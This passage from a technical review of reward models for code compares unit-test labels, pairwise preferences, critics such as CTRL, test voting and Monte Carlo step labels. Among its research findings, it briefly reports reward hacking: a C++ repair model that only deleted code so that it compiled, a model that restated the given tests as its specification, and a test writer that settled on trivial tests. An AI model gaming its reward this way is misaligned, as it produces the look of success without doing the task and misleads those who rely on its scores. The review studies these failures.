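The measures probably favour squared error, though. Wang and colleagues appear to pool the solutions to all 175 problems before computing them. If each problem supplies equally many passing and failing solutions, only one in 175 of the comparisons used to compute the AUC is between solutions to the same problem. The rest are between solutions to different problems, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't train the model to compare. A reward model that could only recognise easy problems would get a good AUC but be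 useless for choosing among solutions to one problem.

Pooling doesn't fully explain the Bradley-Terry model's poor result, because the model also did worse than the checkpoint it started from. The extra training may have moved the score levels of different problems further apart, or it may have made the model worse at judging code. Accuracy on pairs from the same problem would distinguish these explanations. The paper's main text mentions pairwise accuracy as a measure, but the results table doesn't include it.

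The benefit in actual use was much smaller than one would expect from the rise in AUC. Without a reward model, the system submits the last program that passed the public tests. Letting the squared-error model choose instead changed the share of solved problems by between −0.3 and +2.2 percentage points in five configurations, and 2.2 points is four problems out of 175. The group compares its squared-error model with the starting checkpoint for choosing programs, but not with the Bradley-Terry version.

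### CodeScaler, a pairwise method that depends on tests

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, used the same starting checkpoint, the same collection of problems and the same Bradley-Terry loss, and report an improvement. They built their reward model, CodeScaler, as follows:

1. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained language model, to solve DeepCoder's 24,000 problems by reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem.
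2. They discarded the solutions from the first 100 of 250 training steps. From the rest, they paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs.
3. For about 30% of the samples, they added a pair in which the rejected program solves a different problem. This teaches the reward model to check that a program answers the question.
4. They trained the Skywork checkpoint on all these pairs for three passes.

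CodeScaler uses the same loss as an ordinary pairwise reward model. But most of its labels come from running tests (the exceptions are the pairs added in step 3), so a general preference dataset could not replace them.

The same distinction applies to the paper's claim to improve a language model "without requiring any test cases". Qwen3-8B-Base gained an average of 14.64 points across four coding benchmarks after training on 44,000 problems with CodeScaler as the reward. That training run executed no tests, but CodeScaler had already learned from test results on 24,000 of those problems. Training on the 24,000 alone raised the average by 13.60 points, so the other 20,000, which never had tests, added about one point.

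CodeScaler's improvement over its starting checkpoint depends on the measure. On the code section of RM-Bench, agreement rose from 73.6 to 76.9. In best-of-8 selection, the starting checkpoint averaged 41.17, while CodeScaler averaged 42.88 in one table and 44.15 in another, so the gain is either 1.7 or 3.0 points. CodeScaler correctly ranked 87.9% of pairs from its language model's training records, but its own training pairs came from those records, so this figure may partly reflect memorization.

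In an independent test, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, had several reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem. In C++, the rank correlation with the test results was 0.38 for the Skywork checkpoint and 0.44 for CodeScaler, with similar increases in Java and Python. The Bradley-Terry loss can therefore work well on test results, and the drop in Wang and colleagues' experiment probably comes from their data, their settings or the pooled measures.

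The loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a given problem, and this matters when CodeScaler serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Code that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0, and any other program with score s gets ln(1 + e^s), which is always above 0. At a score of 3.77, the average for incorrect solutions, the reward is 3.8. At a score of −5 it is 0.007, hardly more than for code that doesn't parse. The penalty for unparseable code can therefore vary arbitrarily from problem to problem.

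### The rule that turns results into pairs

Two groups can run the same tests on the same programs and still train on different pairs if they use different rules to pair the programs. *VERIRL* (Teng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model for Verilog, a hardware description language. The team ran each program on several testbenches, the hardware equivalent of unit tests, and paired two programs only if the better one's pass rate was above 80%, the worse one's was above zero, and the gap was more than 40 percentage points. For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser rule that treats any pass rate above 70% as good.

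Suppose eight programs have pass rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 90%, 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%. The three rules give these pairs, if the looser one counts all the remaining programs as bad:

| Rule | Pairs | Pairs in which the chosen program fails a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tests passed against any failed (CodeScaler) | 15 | 0 |
| Above 70% against the rest (CodeScaler variant) | 16 | 4 |
| VeriRL's thresholds | 4 | 1 |

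Zhu and colleagues found that the strict rule worked better, and attributed the difference to the faulty programs that the looser rule accepts. The evidence is weak. Language models averaged 38.56 when trained with the strict rule and 37.94 with the looser one, and the looser rule gave better results on two of the four benchmarks. Its lower average comes mainly from MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

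Some of VeriRL's labels come from running revised versions of a program instead of the program itself. Many of the Verilog programs passed no testbenches or didn't compile, so Teng and colleagues had the language model revise the worst ones and gave each original the average score of its revisions. If a program fails every testbench and its two revisions pass 20% and 60%, its score changes from 0 to 40%, and it can now be the rejected half of a pair. Someone who reran the testbenches on the original would get 0 and might conclude that the published data were wrong.

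### How test labels go wrong

Faulty code can pass a weak test. The unit test described earlier, for a function that should return the largest number, inputs 3, 9 and 2 and checks that the result is 9. A program that always returns the second number passes this test. Because that program has no branches, the test also achieves full branch coverage, the standard that the synthetic dataset KodCode requires of its tests.

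In one configuration tested by Wang and colleagues, the search produced at least one fully correct program for 122 of the 175 problems, but the submitted program was correct for only 100. For the other 22, the system must have submitted a program that passed the public tests and failed the private ones. Relying on weak public tests alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice on about one problem in eight. This isn't the share of faulty programs that pass the public tests, since the system could choose from up to 60 programs per problem.

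A wrong test rejects correct code. If the expected answer for 3, 9 and 2 were mistakenly 3, every correct program would fail, and a program that returns the first number would pass. Tests written by language models are especially likely to be wrong. For KodCode, GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the developers kept the pairs that agreed, so a solution and test that shared a misunderstanding would both be kept. DeepCoder keeps a problem only if an official solution passes all its tests. This removes most wrong tests but not weak ones, because a correct solution passes weak tests too.

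To see how much the source of the tests matters, Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on solutions to KodCode problems. They then used each reward model to train a language model on a third set of problems. The language model trained with the DeepCoder reward model scored 0.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on CodeForces. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to test quality, but the two datasets also contain different problems, which may explain part of the difference.

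The same test error affects pass/fail labels and pairwise preferences differently. In the earlier example of eight solutions, three passing and five failing, suppose one of the three is faulty and passed only because the tests are weak. One label in eight is then wrong, but the faulty program is the chosen one in five of the 15 pairs. Those five pairs teach the reward model to favour one faulty program over another. None of them is reversed, since that would also require a sound program to fail.

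Pairwise preferences are safer than separate labels when an error affects every solution to a problem. If the expected answer is wrong and all eight solutions fail, including three correct ones, separate labels teach the reward model that the three correct programs are bad. The pairwise method skips the problem because there is no passing solution to pair with a failing one.

### What tests leave out

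Unit tests normally check what a program returns, so they don't measure how readable or maintainable it is. They also need code that runs by itself, but most real code depends on other files and libraries. Timing a program can measure its speed, but Paul and colleagues warn that the results are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment.

Their project, Themis, therefore covers five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. It includes a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages, and reward models trained on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. All the training labels are pairs, but they come from quite different sources:

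- **Changes on GitHub.** When a developer replaces a piece of code with a better version, the new version becomes the chosen program and the old one the rejected program. Classifiers look for changes that fit one of the five criteria, and several language models have to agree that the change has a single clear purpose. A language model then writes an instruction that the code could be an answer to.
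- **Programming contests.** Existing datasets supply programs that differ in correctness, running time or memory use, based largely on execution.
- **Inserted bugs.** Paul and colleagues took answers written by language models and added errors to them. The label is known in advance, so nobody has to judge the pair.

The GitHub labels differ from both test results and ordinary human preferences. A developer decided to replace the old version with the new one, but nobody was asked to compare the two for readability, and models were used to select which changes to include.

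The agreement rates on the Themis benchmark show that a reward model learns little about the other criteria from correctness alone. All the models in this table have 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Readability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork checkpoint | 87.3 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler | 87.4 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Themis, correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
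| Themis, readability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Themis, all pairs | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

The three Themis models give the cleanest comparison. The model trained only on correctness scores within 1.5 points of the full model on correctness but 24 points below it on readability. The model trained only on readability pairs also scores below the full model on readability, so training on one criterion seems to help with others, although the full model also had more data.

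CodeScaler's extra training on test results hardly changed its agreement on correctness here, although it gained 3.3 points on RM-Bench. Its readability score fell by 1.6 points, a difference of 24 pairs out of about 1,500, which could easily be chance. The Themis models have an advantage on this benchmark because many of its pairs were collected from GitHub by the same procedure as their training data, though from different repositories.

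Themis also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with two added terms. One is meant to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero, as with scores of 1 and −1. Unlike pass labels, this doesn't show whether the programs are any good, because the scores for two excellent programs and for two terrible ones would both be centred on zero. The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the whole expression, including this term, so a reimplementation that minimises the loss as written would push the sum away from zero.

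### How noisy are human preferences?

Human preferences can cover readability and design, but people often disagree. In the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues described earlier, labelers agreed between about 65% and 85% of the time, depending on their skill and the difficulty of the comparison. If every comparison has a right answer and both raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 65% agreement means each is wrong about 23% of the time, and 85% agreement means about 8%. Judgements of code may be more or less consistent than these judgements of summaries.

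Independent mistakes in pairwise preferences partly cancel out when several people label the same pair. If three people who are each wrong 23% of the time vote on a pair, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Unit tests are more consistent than people, but not necessarily more accurate. If a weak test gives a wrong label, running it again gives the same wrong label, so the only remedy is a better test.

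Collecting more votes doesn't resolve disagreements between people who want different things. One reviewer may prefer the faster of two programs and another the more readable one, but if the data records only "chosen" and "rejected", this difference looks like noise. Naming the criterion removes some of the ambiguity. In Themis, most training pairs include an instruction stating which criterion to judge by. Paul and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 89.8% agreement when trained with these instructions and 87.9% when trained without them. A reproduction that used the same pairs but dropped the instructions could therefore score about two points lower even if its labels and loss were correct.

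## What happens when a method built on unit tests is trained without them?

Replacing the unit tests changes the method, because the replacement rewards something else. Results may get much worse, slightly worse or not worse at all. In one study, a coding model trained with tests written by a language model did about as well as one trained with labelled tests. In another, replacing the tests with a reward model that gave unreliable scores lowered results by more than a third.

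CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning) is a useful case because it uses unit tests at several points, and each would need its own replacement. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses CTRL to train a critic, a language model that reads a problem and a program and describes the program's faults. A second model, the generator, then revises the program. Each critique ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so the critic can also serve as a generative reward model.

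### Where CTRL uses tests

The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and only the critic changes during training. The problems come from TACO, a collection of 26,443 programming contest problems with tests. The group removed problems with malformed tests, duplicates and overlaps with its benchmarks, which left 18,820. Training then has five steps:

1. The generator writes a solution to each problem, and a sandbox runs it on the problem's tests.
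2. The result determines a hint. If the program passes everything, the hint calls it correct and recommends brief praise. If it fails everything, the hint recommends a fresh start. If it fails some tests, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashes, the hint gives the error message.
3. The model writes a critique with the hint in view. The group discards critiques that mention the hint.
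4. The critic learns to write these critiques from the problem and the program alone, so it has to work out for itself what the hint gave away.
5. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the generator makes one revision from each. The reward is 1 if the revision passes all tests and 0 otherwise. As in RM-R1, training compares each reward with the average of its group.

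Tests therefore determine which problems are usable, what the hints contain and which critiques get a reward. Rewarding critiques needs the most computing. With four solutions per problem and two passes over the data, the sandbox has to check about 1.2 million revisions.

The finished critic needs no tests. These are the results on CodeContests, a benchmark of contest problems, as percentages of all problems:

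| Feedback on the first attempt | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.88 | | |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| CTRL after step 4 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Full CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Full CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

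The trained critic, which sees no tests, does exactly as well as an untrained critic that does see them.

After step 4, the critic is no better than an untrained one. It leads to more wrong programs being fixed, but also to 38% of the correct ones being broken (3.03 out of 7.88). Someone who rebuilt only this first stage would therefore find no gain in solved problems, even if they implemented it perfectly. Reinforcement learning then adds 3.4 points, about two-thirds of which come from breaking fewer correct programs.

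Step 4 improves the verdicts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 34 to 41 for one class of programs, and reinforcement learning raises it to 45. The paper labels this class "failed" and gives F1 scores between 88 and 96 for "passed". The two headings are probably swapped. Only about 8% of the first attempts pass, and a critic that identified them so reliably would make too few mistakes to score only 41 on the much larger group that fails.

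The gains are also smaller than one might expect from the reported 106.1% relative improvement, which is a rise from 7.88 to 16.24 on CodeContests. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, one round of critique raised the share of problems solved from 38.8% to 41.3%, and five rounds raised it to 42.8%. With GPT-4o as the generator, the untrained critic beat CTRL on LiveCodeBench, 35.4% to 33.4%. Someone who rebuilt CTRL faithfully but tested only that combination could reasonably report that the training doesn't help.

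On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL timed out, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. A rebuild with a stricter sandbox time limit would therefore probably lose more points on the revised programs than on the first attempts.

Xie and colleagues compare the two training stages but don't report a training run without unit tests, so we need other work to estimate how much of the gain depends on the tests.

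### What could replace the tests?

Suppose a group has CTRL's code but only preference pairs to train on. In place of hints from unit tests, it could tell the critic that annotators preferred another answer. That hint doesn't include a failing input, so the critic has to guess whether there is a fault and where. The critiques it is then trained on may contain confident but wrong diagnoses.

The reward is a bigger problem. A preference label applies only to the two answers in a pair, and the revision is a new program with no label. The group would have to train a reward model on the preference pairs and use it to score the revisions, or reward the critic for its verdict instead of its advice.

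*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) rewards a critic model for giving the correct verdict. The critic sees an image, a question and two answers, and the preference label serves as the correct verdict. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* removes the GPT-written reasons that were originally in the training data, so that the model has to produce its own reasons. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but takes the correct verdict from tests. Its model judges whether a coding agent has solved a task, and gets +1 if the verdict matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't.

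A critic trained this way gets the full reward for a correct verdict, even if its advice is useless. CTRL's reinforcement learning instead gives the full reward to any critique whose revision passes the unit tests, including one that calls a faulty program correct.

A language model can judge the revisions in place of unit tests, so that the reward still depends on the quality of the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). For each critique, the generator writes five revisions. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original answer, seeing the pair in both orders. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The critique's reward is the average of these scores.

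RCO's reward seems similar to CTRL's, but the two disagree on common cases. The table gives the reward for a single revision, assuming that the judge likes tidier code:

| What the revision does | CTRL | RCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves a correct program unchanged | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes a correct program tidier | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a correct program tidier, but it now fails on a rare input | 0 | 1 if the judge misses the fault |
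| Fixes two of three faults | 0 | 1 |

The first row could matter a lot, since most of CTRL's gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs. RCO's formula gives a critic more reward for suggesting changes than for leaving a correct program alone, though nobody has measured this in CTRL. The last row may favour RCO, which rewards partial progress where CTRL gives no reward.

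RCO still improves accuracy on code and maths benchmarks. Yu and colleagues trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a mix of dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accuracy after revision was 1.7 to 4.7 points higher with the trained critics than with the same critics before training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gain was 7 to 22 points. The gain may be larger on GSM8K because a language model can check a short calculation more reliably than it can predict what a program will do, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

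The group also trained critics directly on preferences between critiques, with the same judge picking the better of two. This changed accuracy on MBPP by between −0.3 and +1.5 points. People who compared the two kinds of critic slightly preferred RCO's critiques (38% to 29.5%, the rest ties) and clearly preferred the revisions those critiques led to (47.5% to 27%). So a critique that reads well doesn't necessarily lead to a better revision.

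Training on preferences between critiques can still work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to imitate a teacher model's critiques, then trained it with DPO on pairs of critiques. The critic raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6 to 16 points, and all six did better with the DPO version than with the one trained only by imitation. The weak result in Yu and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence against preference training in general.

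Rebuilding CTRL from preference pairs would simultaneously change the hints, the reward and probably the coding problems used for training. If the rebuild scored lower, that would mainly be evidence about these replacements rather than about CTRL, because Xie and colleagues list coding problems that come with unit tests among their assumptions.

### Generated tests and voting

If a group has programming problems but no tests, it can ask a language model to write some. Many will be wrong, but a large number of them can still pick out good programs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, tested this on HumanEval Plus, a set of handwritten Python problems. One model wrote 200 candidate solutions to each problem, and another wrote 100 tests. The group ran every solution on every test and chose the one that passed the most:

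chosen solution = the i with the largest r_i1 + r_i2 + … + r_i100

Here r_ij is 1 if solution i passes test j and 0 if it fails. The benchmark's own tests then checked only the chosen solution.

With GPT-4o as the test writer, increasing the number of tests raised accuracy by 11 points for solutions from Llama3-8B and 5 points for those from Llama3-70B. The benefit was larger on harder problems. More tests can also make up for a weaker test writer. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B was much worse than Llama3.1-70B, but with 100 tests it was about as good. In one configuration, accuracy fell as the number of candidate solutions grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more faulty programs that happen to pass the tests.

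The main experiment used 100 candidates per problem and compared voting with ArmoRM, a general-purpose scalar reward model that doesn't run the code. CodeRM-8B is a small model that the group trained to write tests. The columns show which model wrote the solutions:

| How the solution was chosen | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 53.6 | 73.7 | 67.8 | 83.0 |
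| Highest ArmoRM score | 62.2 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 83.5 |
| Vote, tests by Llama3.1-70B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| Vote, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.0 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 86.4 |

On MBPP Plus, choosing programs by ArmoRM's score was worse than choosing at random for three of the four models, while voting with CodeRM-8B's tests gained 3 to 18 points. This is good evidence that running code helps with selection, but weaker evidence against pairwise training, because ArmoRM isn't specialized for code. A model such as CodeScaler, trained on pairs of passing and failing programs, would be a fairer comparison.

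A single wrong test can change which program wins. Suppose the task is again to return the largest number in a list. Program A is correct. Program B starts with 0 as the largest number so far, so it returns 0 if every number is negative. Program C returns the last number.

| Test | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 9, 2 should give 9 | pass | pass | fail |
| 4, 1, 7 should give 7 | pass | pass | pass |
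| 5 should give 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| −5, −2, −9 should give 0 (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | 3 | 4 | 2 |

B wins the vote. If the last test correctly expected −2, A would win by 4 to 3. The wrong test changes the winner because it contains the same mistake as B. If it expected an unrelated number, such as 6, all three programs would fail it and A would tie with B.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition for when more tests help. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right, a the chance that a faulty program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes every right test and, in this model, fails every wrong one. Its average lead per test over a faulty program is

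μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

If μ is above zero, the correct program almost certainly wins once there are enough tests, but if μ is below zero, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

The tests don't need to be very accurate. For the group's trained test writer, a was 0.365 and b was 0.091, so μ is positive if more than about 13% of the tests are right. This fits the results before training, when only 27.8% of the tests that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote for LiveBench were right, but voting with 16 tests on 16 solutions still raised accuracy from 36.4% to 51.7%.

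The formula assumes that errors are independent, and in the example they aren't. A and B differ only on lists with no positive numbers. If most of the generated tests for such lists expect 0, B will score higher than A however many tests the model writes. As with the KodCode dataset, this is a particular risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests.

If CTRL used generated tests as its reward, they would check whether a revision agrees with the test writer's interpretation of the problem. In Ma and colleagues' study, a single test by CodeRM-8B rejected 39% of correct solutions and accepted 11% of faulty ones. With 100 tests combined, 23% of correct solutions were rejected and 16% of faulty ones accepted. CTRL requires a revision to pass every test, so a correct revision would get no reward if it failed a single wrong test. Someone reproducing CTRL would do better to reward the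 share of tests passed, but that is another change to the method.

Training the test writer alongside the coding model has its own risks. *Code-A1* (2026) balances validity against difficulty in the test writer's reward. When only validity was rewarded, the test writer settled on trivial tests, and the coding model learned little from them.

### Experiments that change the reward

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice for 150 steps, once with labelled tests as the reward and once with tests written by their own model, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. The model improved by similar amounts in both runs at writing programs, writing tests and best-of-16 selection.

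The second run is described as label-free, but its test writer, ReasonFlux-Coder, had learned from labelled tests on about 4,500 problems. In that training, the model was rewarded for generating tests that accepted programs passing the labelled tests and rejected programs failing them. A group without tests couldn't have trained ReasonFlux-Coder. CodeScaler's claim to need no tests has the same limitation.

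Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, replaced the tests with a reward model. SWE-RM reads the full record of a coding agent's work on a software issue and gives the probability that the issue is solved. The group trained the same agent with four different rewards and tested it on four benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
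| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the unit tests, and combining the two did better than either. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the combination reached 54.8% and the tests alone 51.8%. That difference of 15 issues could be partly due to chance, but the combination also led on the other four benchmarks.

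The combined reward adds SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a base of 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail and −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. An attempt that passes therefore never gets less than one that fails, and SWE-RM's score only helps rank attempts with the same test result.

The poorly calibrated model in the last row is the most useful warning for anyone reproducing a reward model, because it was about as good at best-of-N selection as a better-calibrated one. In the group's early experiments, two reward models raised best-of-N accuracy by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one supported steady reinforcement learning and the other made it collapse. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were much closer to the actual chance of success.

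SWE-RM also learned from test results. Shum and colleagues ran tests to label each training record as solved or unsolved, so their experiment removes tests from reinforcement learning but not from the labels. When they trained the model on fewer than 5,000 labelled examples, its selection sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew.

*AuXSpec* (2026) removes one part of the reward at a time and starts every run from the same checkpoint. Its 9-billion-parameter model learns to write programs and formal specifications of what a program should do. The reward combines tests with judgements by language models. Without the tests, the judges accepted programs that the tests would have rejected, and the model's coding improved only slowly. Without the judges, the model restated the given tests as the specification. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new specifications peaked around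 step 100 and then fell.

Checking only whether code compiles takes even less work and needs no tests. *CCrepairBench* (2025) used this check as the reward for repairing C++ programs, with no reward for a genuine fix. Nearly all the repaired programs compiled, but in 96% of those that did, the model had only deleted code.

A critic may sometimes be a better reward than checking every result. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) covers machine learning research tasks, where checking a result means running an experiment. For Qwen-3.5-9B, training with a critic scored 2 to 16 points higher than checking every result in three groups of tasks. The largest gap arose partly because checking every result lowered the model's score from 41.3 to 33.1. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the two approaches scored within half a point of each other in two of these groups, and training with a critic scored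 2.6 points higher in the third.

Results outside code also suggest that what the reward measures matters more than the training algorithm. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers science questions and then revises its answers after criticism. Here too, a model can lose as much accuracy by abandoning right answers as it gains by correcting wrong ones. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy after revision was 38.2% before training, 40.4% with DPO and 40.5% with GRPO, the algorithm that CTRL uses. ReCrit's own method, which rewards good changes and penalises bad ones, reached 51.5%.

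*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) scored the same 16 answers to each prompt with and without a component that runs code to check explicit requirements, so that only the reward varied. The component made the ranking more reliable on prompts with requirements that code can check, but the average gain across all prompts was modest. A reproduction without this component might therefore look nearly as good as the original on a general benchmark.

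None of these studies trains two critics outside code that differ only in whether they learn from checked results or human preference pairs. CTRL gives only indirect evidence. Its critic, trained only on programming, picked the better answer in 64.3% of the pairs in JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and maths. That was comparable to much stronger general models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but CTRL did not include a preference-trained version of the same critic for comparison.

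Scoring well on tests may not always be the right goal. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trained critics to predict whether developers would accept an agent's code. Critics trained only on benchmark test results had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while critics that also learned from real projects reached 0.64 to 0.69. But the benchmark-only critics also did worse than chance at choosing among candidate solutions on SWE-bench, whose tests resemble their training data, so weak training may partly explain their poor results, rather than a difference between passing tests and being useful.

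### What is needed in training and in use

Methods that all "use unit tests" can need them at quite different times:

| Method | Needed in training | Needed for each new problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | Nothing | Tests and a sandbox |
| CTRL | Tests and a sandbox | Critic and generator |
| RCO | Judge model | Critic and generator |
| SWE-RM | Tests to label the data | Reward model |
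| Voting with CodeRM-8B | Reference solutions and a sandbox | Generated tests and a sandbox |

Training CodeRM-8B requires reference solutions because its developers kept a generated test only if a known correct program passed it. They also removed tests that let faulty programs through. Without this second filter, accuracy on MBPP Plus rose by 1.7 points over the untrained test writer, instead of 3.0.

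Test voting doesn't need labelled tests when someone uses it, but it does have to run code. With 100 solutions and 100 tests, each problem takes 10,000 runs, and the pilot experiment needed 20,000. A round of CTRL needs one critique and one revision, so it takes much less computation to use, although training it took over a million sandbox checks.

For coding agents, even the checks during training can be a serious burden, since a single test may require setting up an entire software project. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls test execution an important bottleneck for this reason. Some methods keep the tests in training but use them less. In Cao and He's *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic predicts test results and gives short feedback, but the coding model uses the critic's signal for a group of programs only when the critic agrees with the actual results for that group. Cao and He report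 that their method uses fewer sandbox runs than their baselines.

Someone reproducing CTRL who has tests for the evaluation problems but none for training can show the test results to an untrained critic, which is simpler than replacing CTRL's reward. On CodeContests, this solved as many problems as one round of critique from the fully trained critic. It doesn't help with new problems that have no tests, which are the problems CTRL's training is meant for.

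## Do step labels, reference answers and written critiques raise the same problem?

Step labels, reference answers and written critiques raise the same basic problem as unit tests, because a group that lacks them can't train the same reward model. Some are easier to replace than others. With reference answers and enough computing time, a group can generate step labels without annotators, though many of the labels will be wrong. Written critiques still have to come from people, but a small number of them can help train a model on pairs without critiques.

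### Step labels without annotators

To train process reward models for mathematics, OpenAI paid people to label the steps of the solutions in PRM800K, a public dataset. Reading solutions line by line is slow and expensive, so many groups use Monte Carlo labelling instead, which needs only a reference answer and a language model:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have the language model finish it several times, often eight.
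3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of runs that reach the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one run reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight runs are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

A wrong step can get a good label this way. For example, a solution to the earlier question "What is 17 times 6?", with the reference answer 102, might have the second step "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 43". In five of the eight runs, the model might add 60 and 43 and answer 103, while in the other three it corrects 43 to 42 and answers 102. The faulty step then gets a hard label of 1. Conversely, a correct step in a difficult problem gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake later in all eight runs.

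More runs wouldn't solve this. If each run has a chance p of reaching the reference answer, the chance that the hard label is 1 is

1 − (1 − p)^8

For p = 0.1, this is 57%, whether the step is wrong and the model repairs it in 10% of runs or the step is correct and the model finishes in only 10% of runs. Extra runs measure p more precisely, but they can't distinguish the two cases because p is the same in both.

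The label also depends on which model finishes the solution. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The F1 score was 0.70 when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished the solutions, but 0.55 when the much larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did. Larger models may do worse because they repair more mistakes. A group that repeats the labelling with another model will therefore train on different labels, even if the problems, solutions and code are the same.

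### The Qwen team's comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran into these problems. The team collected about 500,000 problems with reference answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and labelled each step using eight runs. The resulting process reward model was much worse at finding errors than one trained on the far smaller PRM800K.

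The team then compared three sources of labels, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model each time:

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

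The best-of-8 column gives the share of correct final answers, averaged over seven benchmarks. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without errors.

The second and third rows give the clearest comparison because only the labels differ. Using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points. The human labels' lead is harder to interpret because PRM800K also has different problems and solutions. Its problems all come from one benchmark, MATH, so it is more impressive that the model trained on PRM800K also did best on the harder competition problems.

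On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, compared with 97% for the model trained on the judge's labels. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, both accepted more than 90%. Correct steps in hard problems may often have got a 0 because the runs failed later on, which would explain this pattern. The model trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite fault on OlympiadBench, accepting 94% of the sound solutions but finding the error in only 7% of the flawed ones. So the same labelling technique can produce a reward model that is too strict or too lenient.

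Zhang and colleagues attribute the low ProcessBench scores to Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates the chance of future success, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. They attribute the reversed order in the best-of-8 column to the evaluation.

### The bias in best-of-N evaluation

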